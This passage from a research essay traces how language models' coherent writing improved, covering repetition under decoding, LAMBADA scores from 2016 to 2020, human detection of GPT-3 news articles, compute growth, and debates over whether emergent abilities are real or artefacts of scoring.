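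But better decoding did not remove every fault. In one example, Holtzman and colleagues gave a model an opening about whales stranded on the Australian coast. Beam search repeated the same statistic, and sampling from the full distribution produced a nonexistent animal called the "umidauda". Nucleus sampling avoided both problems, but the whales turned into birds partway through the text.

The evidence for the earlier LSTMs is less direct, but it suggests that better decoding could have improved their text far less. A little more randomness would have stopped Karpathy's network from repeating itself about startups, but his samples from more random settings were full of broken sentences. A decoding rule can only choose among the options to which a model assigns a high probability. If an LSTM makes nearly the same predictions whether Maria or her brother owned the bicycle, no rule can reliably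 pick the continuation with the right owner.

### Degeneration in recent models

Larger models loop less, but size alone doesn't eliminate looping. Li and colleagues found that in the OPT family of models, repetition under greedy decoding fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off. The 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself often. Further training on examples of instructions and answers helped only when the examples contained little repetition. In Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, training on one set of examples reduced the share of repeated word pairs from 48% to 15%, while training on a more repetitive set raised the share to 54%.

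In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) looked for loops in 16 more recent models with published parameters. They gave each model openings with no topic, such as "Actually,", and let it write up to 4,096 tokens with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. They also left out the markers that normally identify a chatbot's input as a conversation. In 6.8% of the texts, a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and took up at least 5% of the output. The rate ranged from 1.9% for the DeepSeek models to 10.3% for the Qwen models.

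This rate is higher than the 0.36% for GPT-2 with nucleus sampling, but the newer models could write about 20 times as much text, which gave them more chances to start looping. DeepSeek's loops began about 3,000 characters into the text on average and Qwen's more than 6,000, both well beyond the 200-token limit in the GPT-2 tests. Once started, a loop nearly always continued until the model reached its length limit. Chatbot users would rarely see this, because with the usual conversation markers the models tended to answer such an opening with a short question about what the user wanted.

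## How much changed between 2018 and 2020

A capability jump is a large gain in ability in a short time. People who say that language models made one around 2020 can mean different things. They may mean a break in the trend, in which the best models improve much faster than in earlier years. They may mean a threshold in model scale, where models above a certain size mostly have an ability that smaller models mostly lack. Or they may mean a surprise to forecasters, a gain much larger than informed people expected.

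Each of these can happen without the other two. Suppose scores on a reading test rise 5 points whenever training compute grows tenfold, and compute has grown tenfold every year. A company then announces that its next model will use 100 times as much compute as its last, and a year later the best score is 10 points higher. The trend over time has broken, because the gain is twice the usual one. But the score still rises smoothly with scale, and anyone who read the announcement could have predicted the gain.

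Suppose a laboratory trains a language model in eight sizes, and only the versions with more than a billion parameters can write rhyming verse. Rhyming then has a threshold in scale. But if specialised programs have rhymed perfectly for years, the best score on rhyming doesn't change, and if earlier experiments pointed to the same threshold, the result surprises nobody.

A steady trend can also produce a surprise. Suppose translation scores had risen by 2 points a year for a decade, and just as evenly with model size, but experts had become convinced that the scores had reached a limit. Another 2-point rise would then surprise them.

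To look for a break in the trend, we need a test that researchers gave to models before, during and after the change. LAMBADA, the last-word test, comes closest.

### Guessing the last word of a passage

*The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) collects passages from unpublished novels. People can guess the last word of each passage if they read the whole passage, but not if they read only the final sentence. In one passage, the narrator sits under a tree and has a breakfast of toast, fresh fruit and cold water. The final sentence is "It almost made up for the lack of ___", and the missing word is "coffee".

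To find such passages, the researchers first discarded any whose last word had a probability of 0.00175 or more (about 1 in 570) according to any of four simple language models. One person then read each remaining passage and guessed its last word. If the guess was right, a second person tried. If that guess was right too, up to ten more people saw only the final sentence and had three guesses each. A passage went into LAMBADA only if none of these later readers guessed the word. About one in 25 qualified, mainly because the first reader was wrong about 85% of the time. This left 10,022 passages averaging 75 tokens, of which the researchers reserved 5,153 for the final test.

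LAMBADA therefore tests only words that depend on distant text, which have little effect on a model's average loss. In more than 80% of the passages, the missing word appears earlier in the passage, and nearly half of the missing words are names. So a model usually has to work out which person or thing in the passage belongs at the end.

Paperno and colleagues trained five standard models on about 200 million words from other novels, then tested them. The two n-gram models got 0.1% of the last words right. A plain recurrent network, an LSTM and a memory network (a design with a separate store for earlier text) all scored 0%. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage, which is often a character's name, scored 7.3%.

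These models were not bad at prediction in general. On randomly chosen passages from the same novels, the LSTM got the last word right 21.9% of the time, and even the weakest of the five was right 8.5% of the time.

### Scores from 2016 to 2020

Scores soon rose, partly because researchers changed the task. *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (Cheng and Erk, 2019) reports that a model reached 49% in 2017 by choosing its answer from the words in the passage instead of from its whole vocabulary. This method always fails on the test passages that don't contain the answer, about 19% of them, but it gives the model far fewer words to choose from. In 2018 a model that also learned to keep track of the characters in a passage reached 59.2%.

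The two versions of the task give very different results. *Universal Transformers* (2018) tested a variant of the transformer on both. Cheng and Erk report a score of 56%, presumably for picking a word from the passage, while Radford and colleagues report 19% for ordinary prediction.

GPT-2 scored 52.7% with ordinary prediction in 2019. Most of its mistakes were words that could continue the sentence but not end it. After "She handed the letter to", for example, "the" is a reasonable next word, but it can't be the last one. When Radford and colleagues ruled out very common words of this kind, the score rose to 63.2%.

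*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, took this idea further. GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA without solved examples in the prompt, and 86.4% with several. Each example had a blank for the last word, so GPT-3 could infer that exactly one word was missing. Cheng and Erk cite an estimate that people score 86%.

| Year | Ordinary prediction | With an easier format |
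|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.1% (n-gram models) | 7.3% (random capitalised word) |
| 2017 | – | 49% (picking from the passage) |
| 2018 | 19% (Universal Transformer) | 59.2% (picking from the passage) |
| 2019 | 52.7% (GPT-2) | 63.2% (GPT-2, common words ruled out) |
| 2020 | 76.2% (GPT-3) | 86.4% (GPT-3, solved examples) |

With ordinary prediction, the largest gain came in 2019, when GPT-2 beat the previous score by 34 points. The largest gain with an easier format, shown in the right-hand column, came in 2017, when researchers let models pick their answer from the passage. Scores in that column rose by only 14 points over the next two years, then by another 23 with GPT-3 in 2020, which was a break from the recent trend. The table leaves out Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model that reached 68.0% earlier in 2020. GPT-3 beat it by 8 points without solved examples and by 18 with them.

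Accuracy also doesn't show some of the earlier progress, because it counts only a model's top guess. The LSTM of 2016 got nothing right, but it typically ranked the correct word 324th out of 60,000, and a later model that ranked it tenth would still have scored 0%. Perplexity on the last word does reflect such gains. Radford and colleagues give 99.8 as the best earlier figure, also from 2016. GPT-2 reduced it to 8.6 and GPT-3 to 3.0.

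The average penalty for the last word fell from 6.6 bits in 2016 to 3.1 with GPT-2 in early 2019, then to 1.6 with GPT-3 about 15 months later. It fell no faster in the second period than in the first. The comparison is rough because the models used different vocabularies, but on this measure 2020 looks like another year of quick progress, with no obvious break.

### How much of the rise to believe

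A rise from 0.1% to 86.4% in four years overstates the improvement, partly because the starting point was artificially low. Paperno and colleagues had removed the passages that were easy for simple language models, and they acknowledged that standard models were "bound to fail on it by design". The four models they used as filters were different from the five they tested, but several were of the same kinds. Later models were tested on passages selected because earlier models did poorly on them. Without the filter, the models of 2016 would have scored higher, though it is hard to know by how much.

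The test also became easier. The official version of LAMBADA is in lower case, with punctuation separated from the words, while OpenAI used ordinary text. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) measured the effect of such changes on T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. T0 scored 18.7% on the official version. Presenting the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions raised this to 27.8%, and switching to OpenAI's version of the text raised it to 40.5%. GPT-3 may have gained less from the format, but its 86.4% is not comparable with the scores from 2016.

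GPT-3's training text also contained part of the test. OpenAI tried to remove the test passages, but a bug left many of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues found that 2,209 of the 5,153 test passages, or 43%, shared a run of 13 words with the training text. GPT-3 scored 86.9% on those passages and 86.0% on the rest, so memorization probably added little. But the rest could happen to be easier, which would hide some of the effect.

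The developers of Gopher, a later language model, avoided this problem. They removed LAMBADA from their training text, and *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives the scores for six sizes of model:

| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|
| 44 million | 30.1% |
| 117 million | 41.2% |
| 417 million | 51.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 62.1% |
| 7.1 billion | 68.5% |
| 280 billion | 74.5% |

The largest model came within two points of GPT-3's 76.2%, so GPT-3's score was not due to having the passages in its training data. Even the model with 44 million parameters got 30% right. Most of the improvement since 2016 was therefore real, though about 76% is a better estimate of where it ended than 86%.

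A high score on LAMBADA doesn't prove that a model can write, however. In late 2019, Cheng and Erk beat GPT-2's score with a model that had a tiny fraction of the parameters and could only pick a word from a passage. They had trained it with extra information about which names and pronouns referred to the same character.

GPT-3 didn't set records on every test. In StoryCloze, a model has to choose the right ending to a five-sentence story. GPT-3 chose correctly 87.7% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a 2019 model trained specially for the task. Someone who followed only the best StoryCloze score would have seen no jump in 2020. GPT-3's advantage was that it could do this and many other tasks without special training.

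### Telling GPT-3's articles from human ones

Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3's writing by asking people whether a person or a machine had written short news articles. They took 25 articles, averaging about 215 words, from the news site newser.com. For each one, they gave GPT-3 three other news articles as examples, followed by the real article's headline and subheading, and it wrote an article of about the same length. A program picked whichever of five attempts was closest in length to the real article, so nobody could select the best one.

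For each model, about 80 people in the United States judged 25 articles, about half of them written by humans. They could answer "I don't know", and the researchers left those answers out. Someone who always guessed would be right about 50% of the time. Other participants judged articles from a deliberately bad control model, which had 160 million parameters, received no headline or examples, and chose its words more randomly than usual.

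A second test used 12 longer world-news stories from Reuters. The originals averaged 569 words and GPT-3's versions averaged 498. About 80 people judged GPT-3's articles and about 80 judged the control's. The researchers excluded nearly a quarter of these participants from the results.

| Source of the machine-written articles | Correct judgments, short articles | Correct judgments, long articles |
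|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 86% | 88% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% | – |
| 350 million | 61% | – |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | – |
| 13 billion | 55% | – |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 52% | 52% |

The gap between 88% and 52% exaggerates what changed between 2018 and 2020, because nobody would normally run a model the way the researchers ran the control. The smaller versions of GPT-3 are a better guide because the one with 125 million parameters is about the size of GPT-1, and the one with 1.3 billion is slightly smaller than the largest GPT-2.

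A participant who recognised 24% of the articles for certain and guessed the rest would be right 62% of the time. By the same calculation, the scores of 76% and 52% correspond to recognising 52% and 4% of the articles. Readers were therefore already having trouble with a model of GPT-2's size, at least when it had GPT-3's training text and three examples to follow. GPT-2 itself was not in the experiment and might have done worse. The scores are also noisy, since people found the articles from a model with 760 million parameters easier to identify than those from a model half its size.

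An article can fool readers without being coherent. Only 12% of judgments correctly identified GPT-3's most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, as machine-written. The article says that the split will create a "theologically and socially conservative" denomination. Two sentences later, it says that the people leaving to form a separate denomination are those who opposed stricter rules against gay clergy and same-sex weddings. Most readers missed this plain contradiction or didn't take it as a sign that a machine wrote the article.

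Readers had less trouble identifying as machine-written a story about the actor Joaquin Phoenix, in which the sentence "You can change your mind" appears three times in a row, but still only 61% of their judgments were right. Brown and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 sometimes repeated itself, contradicted itself, wrote sentences that didn't follow from the ones before, and lost coherence in long enough passages. Older models had the same faults, but in GPT-3 they were rare or subtle enough that most people didn't notice them in 500 words of news.

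### Larger budgets on the same curve

OpenAI changed the design of its models very little between GPT-1 and GPT-3. Radford and colleagues made a few modifications for GPT-2, mostly to keep the training of deeper networks stable. GPT-3 kept the GPT-2 design, except that some of its layers looked back at only part of the context. The models differed mainly in size, training text and compute:

| Model | Parameters | Context | Training compute (operations) |
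|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | 512 tokens | about 10²⁰ |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 1,024 tokens | a few times 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 2,048 tokens | 3.1 × 10²³ |

The compute figure for GPT-3 assumes six operations per parameter for each of its 300 billion training tokens. For GPT-2, Brown and colleagues say only that training took "tens" of petaflop/s-days, compared with several thousand for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The figure for GPT-1 is a guess based on BERT-Base, a Google model of nearly the same size from the same year, which took 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations to train. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, parameters grew about 1,500-fold in two years and training compute, by these estimates, grew about 2,000-fold.

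That is far faster than usual. At the rate of 4.1-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, compute would have grown only about 17-fold in two years. The change looks especially abrupt if we compare only OpenAI's models, because other companies were also building larger ones. Google's T5 used 3.3 × 10²² operations in 2019, about a tenth of GPT-3's total. Still, GPT-3 used nearly 600 times as much compute as BERT-Large, the bigger BERT model of 2018.

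Better chips explain little of this growth. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100 chips, which had been available since 2017, so the company must have used many more of them or run them for much longer. If GPT-2's training cost about $43,000, then 100 times as much compute at the same price would cost about $4 million. That figure is rough, since the ratio could easily be a few times higher or lower. Even so, an ordinary research budget could not cover such an increase without anyone noticing.

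The improvement OpenAI got from each unit of compute was much less unusual. Kaplan and colleagues had already fitted a curve to the loss of smaller models. Brown and colleagues extended the range of compute by another factor of 100, and the loss stayed close to the curve and, if anything, slightly above it. A sudden improvement in efficiency would have put GPT-3's loss well below the curve.

Gains on LAMBADA also didn't speed up as models grew. Among the four versions of GPT-2, accuracy rose from 46.0% with 117 million parameters to 63.2% with 1.5 billion, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase in size. From GPT-2 to GPT-3 the gain was about 6 points per tenfold increase, or 11 if GPT-3 is given solved examples. The Gopher models gained about 21 points per tenfold increase up to 1.4 billion parameters and 5 after that. These figures count against the idea that models suddenly began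 to gain more from each increase in size. They don't show that larger models weren't worth building, because some slowing is natural as scores approach the human level.

Spending explains much less of the earlier rise on LAMBADA. The version of GPT-2 that scored 46% was no larger than GPT-1, and researchers had already built an LSTM with over a billion parameters in 2016. Better designs, more suitable training text and the easier format probably account for most of the improvement up to that point. The improvement from there to GPT-3 came mainly from larger models and the money to train them.

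Between 2018 and 2020, loss improved at an ordinary rate per unit of compute, but the amount of compute used for training grew much faster than usual. If training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year from GPT-1's level, it would not have reached GPT-3's level until late 2023.

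## Whether steady gains in prediction can produce sudden gains in ability

GPT-3's loss stayed close to the curve that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted to much smaller models. A particular ability could still appear suddenly past a certain scale, even if loss falls smoothly. A model has many chances to go wrong in a paragraph, so a small gain in predicting each word could make a large difference to the whole paragraph.

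### Two hundred chances to go wrong

Suppose a model writes a 200-token paragraph and picks an acceptable token with probability p at each step. If a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance of a paragraph with no mistakes is p²⁰⁰. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, increases that chance from about 13% to about 82%.

| Chance that a token is acceptable | 20 tokens (a sentence) | 200 tokens (a paragraph) | 2,000 tokens (a long article) |
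|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 13% | almost 0 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 0.9999 | 99.8% | 98% | 82% |

Each row has a tenth of the error rate of the row above, so the model can write ten times as much text with about the same chance of success. A model whose error rate fell steadily would write good sentences first, then good paragraphs, then good articles. The samples from before 2020 improved in roughly this order. Someone who looked only at whole paragraphs would have seen almost no progress for years and then a great deal.

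However, the rise is less steep than it looks in the table. To go from 10% to 90% success, a model must cut its error rate a little over 20-fold, whether it is writing a sentence, a paragraph or a long article. Longer text requires a lower error rate, but the proportional cut is the same. How steeply success rises with model size therefore depends on how quickly the error rate falls as models grow. If ten times as many parameters cut the error rate tenfold, a model has to grow only a little over 20-fold to go from 10% to 90%. If they only halve the error rate, it has to grow more than 20,000-fold, which is too gradual a rise to call a threshold.

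Errors in real text are also not independent. Some subjects are harder than others, so errors are concentrated in texts about those subjects. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its subjects and has a 2% error rate per token on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, for which the formula gives 13% success. But the model succeeds every time on the easy half and about 2% of the time on the hard half, or 51% overall. GPT-2 also did much better on familiar subjects than on obscure ones.

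Errors also cluster, because one absurd word can cause more errors in the next few sentences. These add to the error count, but they fall in a paragraph that already had an error. For a given average error rate, more paragraphs are therefore free of errors than the formula predicts.

Finally, few tokens put coherence at risk. If only 10 of the 200 tokens could introduce a contradiction or a lost reference, a model that handled each of those 10 correctly 98% of the time would write a coherent paragraph about 82% of the time. The percentages in the table are therefore only illustrative. A mixture of easy and hard subjects would make the real rise more gradual.

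### Abilities that smaller models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, with two solved problems in the prompt. Smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, even as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² training operations, in the version with 13 billion parameters. In LaMDA, a family of Google models, the rise came later, at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. Addition with four or five digits required the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.

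Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases, including performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects such as history, law and mathematics. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while the largest models in three families, with 70 to 280 billion parameters, did much better.

These thresholds depend on the model's design and how it was trained. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a later Google model, did better than chance on 14 tasks, although the full GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model had scored near chance on all of them. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and design changes may explain this, but nobody had tested each difference separately because it would have cost too much. Researchers also first found that further training on written instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters,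 but others soon got similar results with 11 billion, using a different design.

The model size needed for coherent writing can change in the same way. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li got coherent stories from models with a few million parameters by training them on simple text.

### Partial credit

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. A test that gives no credit for a partly correct answer can hide years of progress.

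Suppose a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability p. If the digits are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p⁴, and the average number of wrong digits is 4 × (1 − p). Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the share of correct answers only from 0.2% to 6%, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the share to 41%. The average number of wrong digits falls by 1.2 each time. The same improvement therefore looks sudden when measured by correct answers and steady when measured by wrong digits. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits aren't independent, but they found that the calculation reproduced the general shape of the published curves.

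Researchers tested GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only completely correct answers, scores on the longer answers jumped at the largest model sizes. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens someone would have to change to correct the answer. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

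A small test can also make a weak ability look absent. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more problems, every model they tested scored above chance, even without partial credit.

Multiple-choice tests can create jumps in another way. Suppose every question has two options, and a model raises the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51. Its accuracy goes from 0% to 100%, but its Brier score, which here is the square of the gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to rescore LaMDA's answers on several multiple-choice tasks, the jumps disappeared.

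Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other checking whether the model's top choice is correct. They could rescore only the models whose outputs were available, so it isn't clear that 92% of the jumps would disappear under a finer measure.

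Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They thought this only partly explained the sudden gains, because it didn't show why scores started to rise at a particular size.

### When the whole answer has to be right

A smoother measure can reveal progress, but it may not measure what people need. A sum with three correct digits out of four is still wrong, and a program with one misplaced bracket may not run. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply when they reach about a metre. The post argues that, although many abrupt curves become smooth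 under another measure, reasoning often takes a series of steps, all of which must be right.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt on an all-or-nothing measure and gradual on a finer one. The answer depends on why someone wants to know. Someone deciding whether to use a model for bookkeeping cares about whether it gets whole sums right, but forecasters of what the next model will do should also look at the accuracy of individual digits, because it improves first.

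Coherent writing falls between these two cases. A single slip rarely makes a text useless. Readers can enjoy an article about four-horned unicorns, and most people missed the contradiction in GPT-3's article about the Methodists. The value of a model's writing should therefore rise more gradually than its score on exact arithmetic. But an article that changes its subject halfway through fails, however good its sentences are.

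Finer measures also don't solve the problem of predicting what a model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) distinguished a model's general performance, which is predictable, from its performance on a particular task, which "can sometimes emerge quite unpredictably and abruptly at scale" (quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues). A developer could therefore forecast a planned model's loss fairly well and still not know whether the model would be able to add numbers.

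In principle, the developer could break a task into steps and measure progress on each one. Windows on Theory points out that people often don't know how to do this before they have solved the task. The steps are obvious for three-digit addition, but to measure progress toward writing a consistent story, someone would have to list everything a writer keeps track of and build a test for each item.

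Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how hard such forecasts were. With one solved example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a design that also reads the text after each word. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance without that change.

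Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists didn't think Schaeffer and colleagues had fully refuted emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Models of the same size that succeed or fail

Some jumps remain even with smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test, at intermediate points in their training. Performance began to improve only after training loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, so all-or-nothing scoring could not have caused it.

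*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines the role of chance. A model starts training with random parameters and usually sees the training examples in random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. Researchers who study the effects of scale normally train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much the result depends on the seed.

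Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit additions. At many sizes, the models formed two groups, one that could usually solve the longer problems and one that mostly failed. As model size increased, the share of models in the successful group rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from low to high.

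Suppose that five model sizes, from smallest to largest, have a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a task. A researcher who trained one model of each size might see two failures followed by three successes and conclude that the third size was the threshold. With other random seeds, the threshold could appear at a different size. The success rate averaged over many seeds would rise steadily with size.

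One counting task also had a real minimum number of layers. Models with a single layer were nearly perfect on the lengths they had seen in training, but none could continue to longer ones, however wide the researchers made them.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, a measure with no cutoff, so the scoring rule hadn't created the split. They found a similar split in grammar, using models trained on artificial English sentences. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move "does" and leave "doesn't" in place. Most six-layer models learned the right rule and scored 100%, but some consistently moved the first auxiliary verb (here "doesn't") and scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently.

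Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of public language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the result of guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher. The threshold was therefore largely for learning to answer multiple-choice questions, not for learning the facts needed to answer them correctly.

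The copies' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, with no sign of the split. Two models can therefore have nearly the same loss even when only one of them can do a particular task.

### Attention patterns that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated what changes inside a model when it acquires an ability. They studied Pythia, a public family of language models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size.

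One task was to continue a repeated sequence. After seeing "1" to "9" in order and then "1" to "8", a model should predict "9". Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied with the random seed. In the training run that the researchers show in detail, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies of the model.

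The jump coincided with a change in attention. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which does its own lookup. Before the jump, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy. Together, these two operations are enough to continue the sequence.

To test whether these patterns were the cause, Baherwani and colleagues took the last copy of the model saved before the jump and replaced the attention patterns in up to 16 of its heads with those from the copy saved after the jump, changing nothing else. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is much stronger evidence of causation than the timing alone.

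Another of their tasks, called indirect object identification, requires a model to keep track of people, as writing a coherent story does. For example, a model might have to complete "Anna and Tom went to the market, and Tom gave a coin to" with "Anna". Older networks often failed at this sort of reference. The Pythia models learned this task abruptly too.

Distance made the right pattern harder to learn. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, it stayed flat for longer before dropping suddenly. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps, but they learned almost immediately when the researchers steered their attention toward the relevant cells.

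These results are compatible with a smooth scaling law. Suppose a model learns 1,000 patterns abruptly, at different times, and each lowers the loss by 0.001 bits. The loss falls by 1 bit in total, in steps too small to notice. Baherwani and colleagues think their findings support this view, which fits the theory that models learn the most useful patterns first.

It is unclear how far these results apply to large models. GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many parameters as the largest Pythia model in the study and more than 100 times as many as the larger Qwen model. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. In both studies, larger models succeeded with more seeds, so chance may matter less for simple tasks at GPT-3's size. Harder tasks could still be near their thresholds at that size, but this is a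 guess, because testing it would require training many copies of such a model, which has been too expensive so far.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports an abrupt change closer to writing. A transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare one character at a time, suddenly went from producing fragments to producing complete words, while its loss curve showed nothing unusual. This result concerns spelling in one very small model, so it doesn't show whether the ability to stay on one subject for a paragraph also appears suddenly.

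### People predict worse and write better

Loss does not directly measure writing ability. People write more coherently than GPT-2, but Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* that people are worse at predicting the next token. The researchers asked 60 people to guess the next token of web pages, one token at a time, and showed them the correct token after each guess. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text. Even a model with 125 million parameters, about the size of GPT-1, did better than every participant.

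Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and they were right 26% to 32% of the time. The task was difficult partly because tokens are often pieces of words, and people aren't used to dividing text that way. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words.

A second experiment estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw two candidate tokens at a time and chose one of 11 levels of confidence, from 99% for one to 99% for the other. By this estimate, people did worse than the smallest GPT-2 model. This result is less certain than the first, because people are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage and some participants found the scoring confusing.

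Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue a text, while a predictor has to weigh all the ways a stranger might have continued it. That requires knowing about the stranger's habits, the website and how common various names are. Much of this knowledge lowers the loss without making writing more coherent.

Models of GPT-1's size were already better than people at predicting text, so it would have been a mistake to expect human-quality writing from the first model that predicted as well as people do. Loss is more informative for comparing models with similar designs and training text, because whatever lowers the loss in one probably lowers it in the others. Even then, loss only ranks the models, and no particular value marks the start of coherent writing.

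### How coherence arrived

In the experiment where people judged news articles, the share of correct identifications fell gradually as the models grew. The largest drop was between the two smallest models, both far smaller than GPT-3. If coherent writing had a sharp threshold in model size, this experiment should have shown it, because readers judged each article as a whole, and such all-or-nothing judgments tend to exaggerate jumps.

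Other results show the same gradual improvement. The Gopher models' scores on LAMBADA rose with each increase in size, without a sudden jump. Consistency scores in *TinyStories* rose steeply among the smallest models and then more slowly. GPT-2 sometimes wrote a coherent page and sometimes didn't, as one would expect if coherence improved gradually from model to model.

The best explanation is therefore a steady fall in errors, whose effect compounds over a paragraph. The abrupt learning in the Pythia models can be part of this explanation. A model may suddenly learn to connect "Tom" with "Anna", but a coherent article depends on many such abilities, which the model acquires at different times. Three-digit addition fits the idea of a threshold better than coherent writing does, because it depends on fewer abilities and readers can't overlook a wrong digit.

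The evidence for this conclusion is incomplete because nobody measured how often models of different sizes wrote a coherent paragraph before 2020, let alone with many seeds. The tests above average over many articles or passages, which can hide sudden gains on particular subjects. The news experiment also could not show a threshold below 125 million parameters.

Because errors compound over a passage, an ability that improves gradually with compute could seem to jump over time if compute grows quickly. As an invented example, suppose that GPT-1 had an error rate of 1% per token, and that each tenfold increase in training compute halved it. GPT-1 would then write a 200-token paragraph without mistakes 13% of the time. GPT-3, released two years later with thousands of times the compute, would do so more than 80% of the time. If compute had grown at the usual 4.1-fold a year, the success rate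 after two years would have been a little over 40%.

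## What researchers expected before the change

To predict in 2018 that computers would soon write coherent articles, a researcher had to estimate how much the loss would fall with more training compute, how good the text would be at that loss, and how much compute somebody would pay for. By January 2020 researchers could estimate the loss well, but hardly anyone had written down a forecast of the text quality or the amount of compute. GPT-3 could therefore surprise people even though its loss followed a smooth curve.

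Statements made before the event are the best evidence of who was surprised, because memories change once people know the result. Gwern (2022) recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that researchers scoffed at the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and six months later said they had predicted it. This recollection also needs some caution, because Gwern is a pseudonymous essayist who champions very large models, and the essay doesn't name the researchers.

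### Forecasts that larger models would do better

Sutskever and colleagues ended their 2011 paper by conjecturing that, with millions of units and billions of connections, it was possible that "brute force alone would be sufficient" for even better performance. GPT-2 came close to that scale eight years later, though with a different design. They were writing about performance in general, which in that paper mostly meant loss. They gave no date and didn't mention stories, articles or any other kind of writing.

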